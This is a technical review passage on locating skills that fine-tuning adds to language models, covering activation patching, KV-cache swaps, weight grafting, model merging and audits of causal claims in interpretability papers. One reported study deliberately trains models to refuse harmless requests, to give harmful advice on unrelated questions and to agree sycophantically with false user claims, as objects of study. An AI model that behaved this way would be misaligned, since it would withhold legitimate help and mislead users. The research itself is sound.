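An experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger test because it compares narrow sites within one layer. The task was month arithmetic, in which Llama-3.1-8B had to name the month a given number of months (up to 95) after a starting month. The base model answered 36.3% of the questions correctly.

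Earlier research had found that this model represents numbers partly as points on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 3, 13 and 23 share a point. After ordinary LoRA training, accuracy rose to 71.9% and the circles at layer 18 became visibly sharper. The researchers then trained another LoRA model only by pushing its layer-18 activations toward ideal circles for the starting month and the offset, without using its answers. Its accuracy rose to 73.3%.

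To test whether sharper circles caused the improvement, Todd and colleagues inserted the fine-tuned model's coordinates in the planes of these circles into the base model, at the final token of each prompt. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They then repeated the test using the directions along which the two models' layer-18 activations differed most, instead of the circle planes. The table shows the results for the model trained on circles, with the gain measured from the base model's accuracy.

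| Inserted into the base model | Accuracy | Share of gain mediated |
|---|---|---|
| Planes of the circles (14 dimensions) | 37.3% | 3% |
| Top direction of difference | 49.2% | 35% |
| Top 16 directions of difference | 68.9% | 88% |
| Top 64 directions of difference | 73.0% | 99% |
| 64 random directions | 37.2% | 2% |

Results for the model with ordinary LoRA training were similar, with 65.5% accuracy for 16 directions and 71.3% for 64.

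The random directions are a weak comparison. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so 64 random ones contain on average only about 1.6% of the squared difference between the two models, and inserting them changes very little. A harder comparison would use other directions that together contain as much of the difference as the top ones do. Adding more of the top directions also necessarily approaches a complete swap of the final token's stream, which would probably transfer most of the skill, so the result is notable only because so few directions were enough.

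Todd and colleagues also investigated what the top 16 directions represent. They inserted fine-tuned activations averaged over all prompts with the same sum of starting month and offset, rather than each prompt's own activations. June is month 6, so four months after June has a sum of 10. This gave 60.5% accuracy in the model trained on circles. Averaging over prompts with the same offset gave 22.2%, which is worse than the base model. The directions therefore seem to represent mainly the sum, while the supervised circles represented the two numbers being added.

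So training that sharpened the circles improved the skill, but the circles didn't mediate the improvement. They still mattered for training, since the same procedure in random planes lowered accuracy to 28.4%. Training can improve a skill by targeting a part of the model that doesn't mediate the gain, much as editing a fact can succeed at layers other than those causal tracing identifies.

In a second task, the base model relied on a representation that accounted for little of the improvement from fine-tuning. The task was to predict where lines break in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters since the last break as a point on a helix. Removing the three main directions of this representation at layer 5 greatly increased the error, so the base model needs them. But inserting a fine-tuned model's helix coordinates lowered the average error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.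 The error was 7.3 for the model trained on an ideal helix and 4.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, so the helix mediated only about 10% and 7% of the respective improvements.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Loos and Eberle divided the computation by time instead of by layer. They tested whether fine-tuning changes a model's behavior by changing how the model processes the prompt or how it generates the answer.

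For each token, an attention head computes a key and a value. The key affects how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive if they do. A model stores the keys and values from all its heads in a key-value (KV) cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through this cache.

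If the base model writes an answer using the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt, then fine-tuning has affected how the prompt was read but not how the answer is written. Swapping the models reverses this. Loos and Eberle did both at three levels of coverage:

- All prompt tokens except the last: the receiving model processes the last prompt token itself and continues from there.
- All prompt tokens: the receiving model still chooses the first word of the answer, but later words use the other model's keys and values for the whole prompt.
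- All tokens: after the receiving model chooses each word, the other model's keys and values for that word also replace its own.

The receiving model still uses its own weights to choose each word, so the experiment can show whether a behavior depends on reading or writing. But the complete cache includes every layer and every earlier token, so finding that the behavior depends on reading would not localize it to a small part of the model.

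The researchers trained a separate LoRA version of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for each of 12 tasks. Most attention layers in Qwen3.5-4B keep a running summary of the text instead of separate keys and values, so the researchers copied that summary.

Four tasks taught conventions: always answering in German, writing only in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and showing reasoning steps despite an instruction to give only the answer. Four taught dispositions. In three of these, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The fourth taught the model to agree with a user's false claims (sycophancy). The last four taught capabilities: extracting shipping records into a specific format, labeling the structure of requests, and converting Georgian or Hungarian spelling into pronunciation.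 Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, with 20 answers sampled per prompt.

Conventions mostly transferred when the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache, although lowercase writing reached only about 48% in Qwen2.5-7B. Dispositions often transferred substantially once the patch included the last prompt token. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 7.2% of the time after training on bad medical advice. The base model gave them 0% of the time with its own cache and 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache for all tokens, which is about two-thirds of the total effect. Capabilities mostly failed to transfer, apart from some success with pronunciation.

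In the other direction, giving the fine-tuned model the base model's cache mostly removed the conventions and dispositions but usually left the capabilities intact. Loos and Eberle summarize both directions in a table.

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| Cache is sufficient in the base model | German, refusal, lowercase, harmful answers, sycophancy; reasoning steps in the Qwen models | Reasoning steps in Llama |
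| Cache isn't sufficient in the base model | Harmful answers in Qwen, if the patch omits the last prompt token | Shipping records, labeling requests, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

The top-right cell is the redundant case, where either the cache or the fine-tuned weights used for writing can produce the behavior alone. Its only example is uncertain, because Llama already wrote out reasoning steps fairly often before fine-tuning, so removing the fine-tuned cache couldn't eliminate the behavior. In the bottom-left cell, the behavior requires both the cache and the weights. The categories are approximate. For example, lowercase writing is in the top-left cell, although it moved only partway in either direction in Qwen2.5-7B.

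Stricter scoring might explain some of the low scores for capabilities, but probably not the whole difference between the types of task. An answer counted as German even if it contained mistakes, but a shipping record had to be right in every field. If the patched base model got each of ten fields right 80% of the time, only 11% of its records would pass. However, next-token probabilities, which don't require a perfect answer, also generally stayed closer to the base model's for capabilities.

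A cache can be trained to carry a capability. Loos and Eberle cite other research in which trained caches matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Their own result therefore concerns what ordinary fine-tuning puts in the cache, not what a cache could hold. They suggest that for conventions and dispositions, fine-tuning may mostly activate behavior that the base model can already produce. For instance, the base model can already write German, but it can't produce a set of labels that appears only in the fine-tuning data.

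Patching the cache one token at a time showed that a few tokens had most of the effect. To measure this, the researchers compared the patched model's next-token probabilities with those of both original models. If $D_{\text{base}}$ and $D_{\text{ft}}$ are the average KL divergences from the patched model to the base and fine-tuned models, the score is

$$s = \frac{D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{base}} + D_{\text{ft}}}$$

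The score is 0 when the patched model matches the base model and 1 when it matches the fine-tuned model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score for several conventions and dispositions rose sharply at certain tokens in the standard opening instructions and in the markers around the user's message. Most of the user's words made little difference. The last token of the prompt had a large effect on dispositions, which explains why leaving it out mattered so much. Qwen3.5-4B had no opening instructions, and almost all the change came in the last few markers before the answer.

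These tokens were the same in every training example, so Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can "write" a behavior into them. This is much closer to localization than the whole-cache result. But the patches always grew from the beginning of the text, so a later token that only repeats information from an earlier one would seem to have no effect. Patching each group of tokens alone would help check for this.

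### Coherence and training settings

A patched model might lose a behavior only because it can no longer write sensible text, so Loos and Eberle had a language model rate the coherence of answers for the conventions and sycophancy. Average scores stayed between 97 and 99 out of 100 across models, directions and levels. They also used a program to check every answer in all 12 tasks for repetitive loops.

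Answers rarely got stuck repeating themselves, except when fine-tuned models labeled requests using the base model's cache for all tokens. In that case, 41% of answers from Qwen3.5-4B, 34% from Llama and 17% from Qwen2.5-7B did. The loss of labeling ability under this patch is therefore partly due to the patch damaging the model's output. When the patch covered only the prompt, the ability mostly survived, so the table lists it as not relying on the cache.

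The results for conventions depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The researchers tested this most thoroughly by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German. The table shows the percentage of German answers when the patch covered all prompt tokens except the last. The 78–97% figure is the range across all LoRA learning rates tested.

| Training | Learning rate | Base model with fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with base cache |
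|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 or lower | 78–97% | About 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 78–97% | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 78–97% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 72% | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 21% | 97% |

The main experiments used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001, where the fine-tuned model needs its own cache to answer in German. At higher rates, the cache is still sufficient, but the model no longer depends on it. With full fine-tuning at the highest rate, the cache is not sufficient, and the behavior comes mostly from the weights used to write the answer. Changing how the model is trained can therefore move the same skill in the same base model from the top-left cell of the earlier table to the top-right and then toward the bottom-right.

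Full fine-tuning gave almost the same results as LoRA did at about eight times the learning rate. Fully training only the matrices that LoRA modifies had a similar effect to training the whole model, so the difference seems to come from LoRA's low-rank restriction, not from which matrices it trains. The rank mattered only at higher learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the share of German answers with the base model's cache was 10–17% for ranks up to 8 and 65% for rank 512.

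German in the other two models and refusal in Qwen2.5-7B also depended less on the cache at higher learning rates. The trend was less clear for harmful answers. In full fine-tuning, the prompt cache transferred very little of that behavior, and the base model gave harmful answers at most 1% of the time, compared with 5–8% for the fine-tuned models. The result for capabilities was more stable. Even with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0001, the base model produced no correct shipping records or request labels with the fine-tuned cache.

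## Telling where a skill is written from where it takes effect

Activation patching can point to a component that fine-tuning never changed, because the component's output depends partly on earlier components. Fine-tuning can also change an early component that affects the answer only through later components.

### Changed weights and changed inputs

Let $f(u; w)$ be the output of a component with input $u$ and weights $w$. The difference between its outputs in the two models splits exactly into two parts:

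$$f(u_{\text{ft}}; w_{\text{ft}}) - f(u_{\text{pre}}; w_{\text{pre}}) = \big[f(u_{\text{pre}}; w_{\text{ft}}) - f(u_{\text{pre}}; w_{\text{pre}})\big] + \big[f(u_{\text{ft}}; w_{\text{ft}}) - f(u_{\text{pre}}; w_{\text{ft}})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the component's weights while it receives the base model's input. The second is the effect of the different input it receives in the fine-tuned model, which comes from changes in earlier layers. Grafting the component's weights into the base model adds only the first bracket, while inserting its fine-tuned output adds both. If fine-tuning did not change the component's weights, the first bracket is zero and the graft has no effect, even if inserting the output has a large one.

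Suppose three components process a positive film review in sequence. A is a group of early neurons that produces a positive signal of strength $a$ at the word "wonderful". B is an attention head that copies this signal to the final position and multiplies it by $b$. C is a group of late neurons that multiplies the result by $c$ to give the log-odds in favor of "great". The log-odds are then $abc$. Fine-tuning raises $a$ from 1 to 3 and $c$ from 1 to 2 but leaves $b$ at 1, so the log-odds rise from 1 to 6, a gain of 5.

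| Component | Changed by fine-tuning | Log-odds after grafting its weights | Log-odds after inserting its fine-tuned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3 (40% of the gain) | 3 (40%) |
| B | No | 1 (0%) | 3 (40%) |
| C | Yes | 2 (20%) | 6 (100%) |

Activation patching attributes as much of the effect to B as to A, although B's weights never changed. It also attributes the whole effect to C, mostly because of what C receives from A through B. Grafting attributes none of the effect to B, but the skill still depends on B's output. Inserting B's base output into the fine-tuned model lowers the log-odds from 6 to 2, while reverting B's weights changes nothing. The shares from the separate grafts add up to only 60% because the changes to A and C multiply each other.

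*Copying Before Suppression* gives a real example of a head whose own weights have a large effect. Three Pythia models had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Early in pretraining they preferred "John", and later each developed a head that lowers the score of the repeated name. The paper reports that copying this one head's late weights into the early model closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap in logit difference between the two stages in the three models. The same test works for a base model and its fine-tuned version.

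### Weight patching

Sun and colleagues applied this kind of graft to individual heads and neurons and compared the results with activation patching. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights. The skills were following six kinds of instruction, such as writing entirely in capitals, avoiding commas or adding a title. The instructions came from IFEval, a benchmark that a program can score.

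For a neuron, they copy the weights that determine when it activates and what it writes. For a head, they copy only the query and output matrices. The query affects which tokens the head attends to, and the output matrix carries its result into the residual stream. In the two newer models, several heads share key and value matrices, so copying those would alter several heads at once. Leaving them out keeps the test specific to one head, but it can miss a head whose useful changes are in its keys or values. This may make neurons look more important relative to heads.

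Instead of scoring answers, the researchers use the direction mentioned earlier, which separates the fine-tuned model's activations with and without an instruction. They average the difference over several hundred prompts per task, at one position in one layer, to get a vector $v$. They score a model $M$ by how closely its activations $z(M)$ at that place align with $v$:

$$F(M) = \text{sim}(z(M), v)$$

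Let $M_{\text{pre}}^{c}$ be the base model with the fine-tuned weights of component $c$. The weight score, averaged over prompts, is

$$E_w(c) = \text{average of}\ \frac{F(M_{\text{pre}}^{c}) - F(M_{\text{pre}})}{F(M_{\text{ft}}) - F(M_{\text{pre}})}$$

The activation score $E_a(c)$ uses the same formula but inserts the component's fine-tuned activations instead of its weights. The two scores correspond to the last two columns of the table above, except that they use similarity where the table uses log-odds.

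Testing components one by one is slow. The 3-billion-weight model has 229,376 neurons, and swapping them individually took about 25 hours. For the largest model it took about 20 days. Sun and colleagues therefore approximate the effect of each swap from the slope of the score in the base model:

$$F(M_{\text{pre}}^{c}) - F(M_{\text{pre}}) \approx \sum_{j \in c} \Delta_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_j}$$

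A single gradient calculation gives the slopes for all the weights, which cut the time for all neurons to between 5 and 28 seconds. Panigrahi and colleagues' mask search relies on the same product of slope and weight change.

The approximation found about two-thirds of the 20 heads that ranked highest by exact swaps. For the top 1,000 neurons, it found 80% in the smallest model but only 53% and 49% in the two larger models. Some of the error probably comes from neurons that are almost inactive in the base model, because their slopes can be close to zero even if the fine-tuned weights would make them strongly active. The researchers ran exact swaps of individual neurons only for this comparison, so their other neuron rankings depend on the approximation.

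### Early neurons and later heads

For the task of writing in capitals, the components ranked highest by activation patching and by weight patching overlapped little. Activation patching gave higher scores to attention heads in the middle layers and some nearby neurons, while weight patching gave higher scores to neurons in early layers.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sequence in which early neurons carry changes that fine-tuning made for following the instruction, middle heads gather and route the resulting signal, and later neurons turn it into words. In the example above, the early neurons correspond to A, the heads to B and the later neurons to C, except that fine-tuning may have changed the heads somewhat.

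They tested this interpretation by removing groups of components and restoring groups in the base model. Removing a few heads with high activation scores sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little. Removing the early neurons with high weight scores also hurt performance, and restoring them helped much more than restoring the heads. One would expect this pattern if the heads mostly relay a signal that fine-tuning creates elsewhere.

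The early neurons seem to work as a group. Removing a fairly small set made the behavior collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for it. The effects of the later neurons were closer to additive. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction, so they don't just make the model better at following instructions in general.

The researchers also traced the inputs of the 20 heads with the highest activation scores. For each head, they calculated which change to its input would most increase the similarity score, then found the 200 neurons whose weight changes pushed most strongly in that direction. On average, 34% to 37% of these neurons, depending on the model, were also among those weight patching ranked highest. If both lists contain 200 neurons, about 0.1% would overlap by chance.

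But this is weaker support than it seems, because the tracing score and the approximate weight score both multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same similarity score. The only difference is that the tracing score counts just the effects that pass through one head's input. The two scores would therefore partly overlap even if the similarity score reflected the behavior poorly.

### Similarity is not behavior

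The vector $v$ comes from the fine-tuned model, so a high weight score means that a component makes the base model's activations more like the fine-tuned model's, not that the base model follows the instruction. Suppose a swap raises the similarity from 0.1 to 0.4, and the fine-tuned model reaches 0.7. Then $E_w$ is 0.5, but if the model starts writing in capitals only when the similarity reaches 0.6, the swap has no effect on its answers. Conversely, a component with a low weight score could still help produce capitals through a route that doesn't involve $v$.

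Sun and colleagues checked that the vectors affect behavior by adding them to the base model's activations. This restored some of the missing accuracy, most clearly in the middle and later layers. They kept only the six instructions for which this worked well enough. These results show that the vectors can control the behavior, but not that a component adding half as much similarity supplies half the skill.

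The choice of layer also limits which components can have a nonzero score. In the main experiments, the researchers measured similarity at layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model, 20 of 32 in the next and 27 of 40 in the largest. Components in later layers can't affect activations already computed at the measured layer, so they all score zero. The finding that the important neurons are early therefore holds only among the layers up to that point. For later components, the researchers used a different score, based on how close the next-token probabilities are to the fine-tuned model's.

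The best evidence therefore comes from restoring groups of components and measuring accuracy on IFEval. Sun and colleagues report that grafting the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model recovered "a substantial portion" of instruction-following performance. Components chosen by weight score consistently did better than those chosen by activation score. But 5% of the neurons in the smallest model contain more than 100 million weights, so these results support ranking components by weight score more than they support localization to a very small region like the one Panigrahi and colleagues found for film reviews.

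### Merging models by component

Sun and colleagues also used the weight scores to merge models specialized in following instructions, programming and mathematics, all based on Llama-2-13B. Ordinary averaging gives each specialist the same influence everywhere. Their method gives specialist $k$ a share of each component proportional to its score there:

$$\alpha_k(c) = \frac{\max(s_k(c), 0)}{\sum_m \max(s_m(c), 0)}$$

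Here $s_k(c)$ is the specialist's exact or approximate weight score. If no specialist has a positive score for a component, all receive equal shares. The table shows average scores over six benchmarks, in percent.

| Specialists merged | Equal shares | Best other merging method | Shares based on weight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and instructions | 34.1 | 34.5 | 37.8 |
| Programming and mathematics | 29.8 | 33.7 | 33.2 |
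| Instructions and mathematics | 34.6 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| All three | 33.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 |

The new method had the highest average in three of the four cases, but without IFEval, the best other method in each row would have been ahead. Merging the programming and instruction models produced a model that scored 54.0% on IFEval, while the instruction model alone scored 35.5%. The merge therefore did more than preserve an existing skill, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depended on locating that skill correctly. Shuffling the scores among similar components before merging would test this. If the shuffled version did equally well, the locations would not explain the gain.

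### Using fine-tuned weights at only some tokens

Weight patching uses a component's new weights throughout the text. Nief and colleagues developed dynamic weight grafting to test which words the new weights need to process. Their mask depends on the token position $t$ as well as the component $c$:

$$\theta_c(t) = \theta_{\text{pre},c} + \gamma_c(t)\,\Delta_c$$

The model processes the prompt one token at a time, using fine-tuned weights wherever the mask is 1 and base weights elsewhere. It stores the resulting keys and values, so later tokens can still use information the fine-tuned weights produced. Grafting all weights at every token before the last is the same intervention as the smallest cache patch that Loos and Eberle used.

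The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 2.8B, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 1.1 2B on which actors appeared together in films. Each of three datasets contained 1,000 invented records, presented as short articles and as questions with answers. One dataset paired real actors with fake films, another used fake actors and fake films, and the third shuffled the casts of real films. A typical test prompt was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". The table shows the results of using all the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at the others.

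| Tokens processed with fine-tuned weights | Recall of the other actor |
|---|---|
| First actor's name | Partial in some models, strongest in GPT-2 XL |
| Final token, here "with" | Good in some cases, stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| First actor's name and final token | Close to the fully fine-tuned model |
| All tokens except those two places | Close to zero, like the base model |

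Nief and colleagues distinguish two routes. In "enrichment", the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while processing the first actor's name, and base weights can sometimes retrieve it later. In "recall", fine-tuned weights at the final token retrieve the co-star even when base weights processed the first actor's name. Either route can be enough in some cases. Together, the fine-tuned weights at these two positions are sufficient and necessary for nearly all of the gain on these prompts.

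The experiment swaps every layer at the chosen tokens, so it identifies places in the text, not a small region of the model. The model has to produce its answer at the final token, so some dependence on that token is unsurprising. Similar results on a question prompt ending in "An actor named" show at least that the effect isn't limited to words such as "with".

Top-five scoring makes recall look more reliable than it is. In one sampled answer from Gemma with fine-tuned weights only at the final token, the correct name, "Uta", counted as recalled because it ranked fifth, although its probability was 0.8% and that of "John" was 90.1%. The same broad pattern appeared when the researchers counted only the most probable token, but each route alone was weaker. The separate routes were also weaker after fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and some ordinary text mixed in.

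### Facts and task format within the final token

Nief and colleagues used the "reversal curse" to find which components recall a fact at the final token. A model trained on sentences that always put one actor first often can't name that actor when given the second. They trained a "task" model on facts in one order and a "relation" model on both orders, then tested the order the task model hadn't seen. The task model had therefore learned what such sentences look like, but not how to answer in the tested direction.

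They grafted parts of the relation model into the task model at the final token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting only the attention output matrices and feed-forward blocks worked almost as well as grafting all the attention and feed-forward weights. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Leaving out the output matrices lowered top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

A second experiment combined parts of the base, task and relation models into a hybrid. It recovered much of the fine-tuned performance only when it had the task model's attention at both the first actor's name and the final token, and the relation model's output matrices and feed-forward blocks at the final token. Attention seems to have learned how to handle this kind of sentence, while the output matrices and later feed-forward blocks learned to retrieve the particular name. This helps separate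 a fact from its format, though the task model had already seen the same pairs of actors in the opposite order. The method worked much less well in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, where recall at the final token was weak.

The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, along with five rewritten versions of each article. Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and the final token still restored nearly all of the gain, while using them everywhere else did no better than the base model. But each route alone was weaker than it had been with the invented records, so the paper also reports whether the right name was among the top 50 tokens. This is only modest evidence that the result extends beyond templates, because there were few articles and Gemma may already have known about the films.

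### Grafting a region and blocking its effect

A weight graft can show that a region contains useful changes, and activation patching can show that a later site has an effect. Even if both tests succeed, the region might affect the answer by another route. A joint test can check whether they are connected:

1. Run the base model on a text and save its activations at the later site.
2. Graft the region into the base model and measure the skill.
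3. Run the grafted model again on the same text, holding the later site at the saved activations.

If $P_{\text{graft}}$ is the score after the graft and $P_{\text{held}}$ is the score with the site held at its base activations, the share of the graft's effect that the hold blocks is

$$\frac{P_{\text{graft}} - P_{\text{held}}}{P_{\text{graft}} - P_{\text{pre}}}$$

Suppose the base model scores 50% on film reviews and the grafted model scores 86%. Holding one head at its base output lowers the grafted model's score to 54%, which removes 32 of the 36 points the graft added, or 89% of its effect. If doing the same to comparable heads lowers the score only to 84%, the graft probably acts mainly through the first head. In the three-component example, grafting A raises the log-odds from 1 to 3, and holding B at its base output returns them to 1. Fine-tuning therefore wrote this part of the skill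 in A, and it takes effect through B.

As in other patching tests, the site has to be narrow. It also has to come after the region, since holding an earlier component would change nothing. For longer answers, the experimenter has to recompute the base activations as the text grows, so that they match the text so far.

If the skill survives, the region may have another route to the answer. The experimenter can check whether the site can carry the effect, even if it isn't the only route, by inserting the grafted model's activations at that site into the base model. In a related test, the experimenter reverts the region in the fine-tuned model, then restores only the site's fine-tuned activations. If the skill returns, the model needed the region mainly for what it supplied to that site.

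A loss of skill can also result from combining activations that don't work together. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports this problem after swapping activations between base and fine-tuned models. In one case, inserting fine-tuned activations at layer 12 lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. The drop was much larger than the difference between the original models. A joint test therefore needs comparison sites where the graft changes activations by a similar amount, and checks on fluency and unrelated skills.

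No study found so far runs the complete joint test. Loos and Eberle come close by running a fine-tuned model with the base model's prompt cache. But they use all the fine-tuned weights, so their test doesn't connect the effect to a particular region. Sun and colleagues have candidates for both a region and a later site, but they estimate the connection from gradients. They could test it directly by grafting the early neurons, holding the middle heads at their base outputs and counting how often the model still writes in capitals.

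## How often published claims meet each standard

Most claims about where a fine-tuned skill is located rest on one or two kinds of test. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many include grafting, removal, repeated runs and mediation, but two published audits of interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) have checked whether researchers' causal conclusions go further than their methods allow.

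### Two audits of causal claims

Joshi and colleagues scored 186 claims from 50 papers on a three-step scale based on Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causation. Step 1 covers associations, such as activations that predict a model's answer. Step 2 covers the effects of interventions. Step 3 covers what would have happened in a particular case under other conditions, along with claims that a mechanism is unique or necessary. Each claim received one score for what the method can show and another for what the wording asserts. The gap between them is

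$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim step} - \text{method step})$$

Suppose that grafting 8,500 weights restores 91% of the gain on film reviews. Grafting is an intervention, so a paper that reports only this effect has no gap. If the paper claims that the weights "encode" sentiment, that wording belongs to step 3 and the gap is 1. If the only evidence were a classifier that can predict a review's verdict from the model's activations, the same wording would give a gap of 2.

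| Gap between wording and method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One step | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two steps | 23 | 12.4% |

Of the 186 claims, 185 had a valid score, and 53.5% of those had a gap (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain it. It was highest in papers that search for circuits, which averaged 64% across 16 papers. Papers on where models store knowledge, the topic closest to skill localization, averaged 50%, but there were only three.

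These rates depend heavily on how one reads ordinary phrases. "The circuit" might mean the only circuit or just the one the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also ignored hedges when scoring claims, although they found an explicit hedge in only three of the 99 claims with a gap.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the initial scoring. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. When seven language models scored all the claims, their agreement on the gap was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the gap rate as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

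The rate also can't be converted into a pass rate for removal tests, because the scoring rules put removing a component at step 2 and the word "necessary" at step 3. A paper that reported that reverting a region removed the skill, and called the region necessary, would have a gap even though the experiment was right for the weaker sense of "necessary" that $L$ measures.

In the second audit, part of the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether authors state the assumptions under which their experiments would support a causal conclusion. One such assumption in activation patching is that the patch doesn't switch on a parallel route that the model normally leaves unused. A large patching effect can't show that this assumption holds, because switching on such a route could also produce a large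 effect.

One coder examined ten papers, most of them on circuits, learned features or activations within a single model. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None ran a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three did a partial sensitivity analysis. In eight, the authors wholly or partly treated a good score on some measure as establishing the causal claim. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and don't present these figures as rates for the field. Even in a random sample, finding none in ten papers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

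Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show what sections the main text contains, so this result adds little to the ten-paper audit. The coders could better judge how authors present their evidence. They found that 19 or 26 papers substitute a score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. Under the stricter count, two of the seven activation patching papers did this, as did all six sparse autoencoder papers. Lin and Liu suggest that published failures of activation patching have helped later work avoid the same mistake.

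*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen without agreed checks. Two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, and a third later found that both were partly right but that their results weren't comparable because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose community guidelines that include running a method on random models, scrambled labels or shuffled weights to see whether it still produces apparent findings. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor, a caution that applies to the tally below.

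### Nine papers and six tests

Neither audit covers fine-tuned skills specifically, so the tally below applies the six standards to nine papers discussed in earlier sections. Each paper compares a base model with a fine-tuned version and links a skill or behavior to a named part, such as a set of weights, a few attention heads or certain token positions. The sample is small and not random, so the counts are not estimates for the whole literature. They also come from a single coder's reading.

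| Test | Met | Partly met |
|---|---|---|
| Grafting restores | The part's fine-tuned weights give the base model most of the gain | Only some behaviors return, or the size of the recovery is unclear |
| Removal destroys | Giving the part its base weights or base activations takes away most of the gain | The skill suffers, but it is unclear how much of the gain disappears |
| Side effects measured | The researchers test other skills under the same intervention | They test only fluency, closely related skills or a merged model |
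| Comparison regions | The part clearly does better than other parts in the same test | The comparison is too easy or covers few alternatives |
| Repeated runs | A new seed or data sample puts the skill in largely the same place | The places agree only partly, the researchers compare only scores, or they change something else |
| Activation mediation | Patching between the models moves the behavior in both directions | Patching works in one direction, or the score doesn't measure behavior directly |

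"Failed" means the researchers ran the test and the result went against the claim. "None" means no such test was found. "None" is the least certain verdict, because a test can be in an appendix, in released code or under another name.

Grafting is scored by the share of the fine-tuning gain it restores, because the ratio to the fine-tuned model's accuracy can be high even when none of the gain is restored. Prakash and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B, whose training on user conversations had raised its accuracy at tracking objects in boxes from 66% to 67%. When they kept the 72 heads they had identified in the base model and replaced all the others with their means, Vicuna-7B scored 65%. The paper reports this as 97% of the full model's performance, but it is below the base model's 66%.

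| Paper | Year | Named part | Grafting | Removal | Side effects | Comparison regions | Repeated runs | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panigrahi and colleagues | 2023 | Individual weights | Met | None | Met | Met | Partly | None |
| He and colleagues | 2024 | Individual weights | Met | None | Partly | Partly | None | None |
| Prakash and colleagues | 2024 | Attention heads | None | None | None | Partly | Partly | Partly |
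| Nief and colleagues | 2025 | Token positions and components | Met | Met | None | Met | Partly | Partly |
| Chaudhury | 2025 | Middle layers | None | Failed | None | Partly | None | Partly |
| Balashov | 2025 | Weights changed by training | None | None | None | None | Partly | None |
| Sun and colleagues | 2026 | Heads and neurons | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | None | Partly |
| Loos and Eberle | 2026 | KV cache | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met |
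| Todd and colleagues | 2026 | Directions in one layer | None | None | None | Met | Partly | Partly |

The next table counts the verdicts for each test, out of nine papers.

| Test | Met | Partly met | Failed | None found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grafting restores | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Removal destroys | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Side effects measured | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Comparison regions | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
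| Repeated runs | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Activation mediation | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

No paper meets more than three of the six standards, and only the paper by Nief and colleagues meets both the grafting and removal standards. Of the 54 cells, 11 (20%) are rated "met". Including those rated "partly met" raises the total to 32 (59%), so the overall rate depends mostly on how strictly one treats incomplete tests. Lin and Liu had a similar problem when two coders judged whether papers disclosed their assumptions. The coders agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, partly because they disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure.

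### Reasons for the verdicts

Panigrahi et al. and He et al. meet the grafting standard because a small share of the weights restored most of the gain on classification tasks. Nief et al. meet it by using the fine-tuned weights at two places in the text. Sun et al. meet it only partly because they call the recovery from 5% of the components substantial but don't make clear what share of the gain it was. Loos and Eberle's smallest cache patch, which amounts to a graft, transferred conventions but not harmful answers in the Qwen models.

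Balashov retrained the subnetwork instead of grafting its values into the base model. A graft would have been weak evidence of localization, because the subnetwork contains nearly every weight that training noticeably changed. Copying those weights would almost reproduce the fine-tuned model whether or not the skill was localized.

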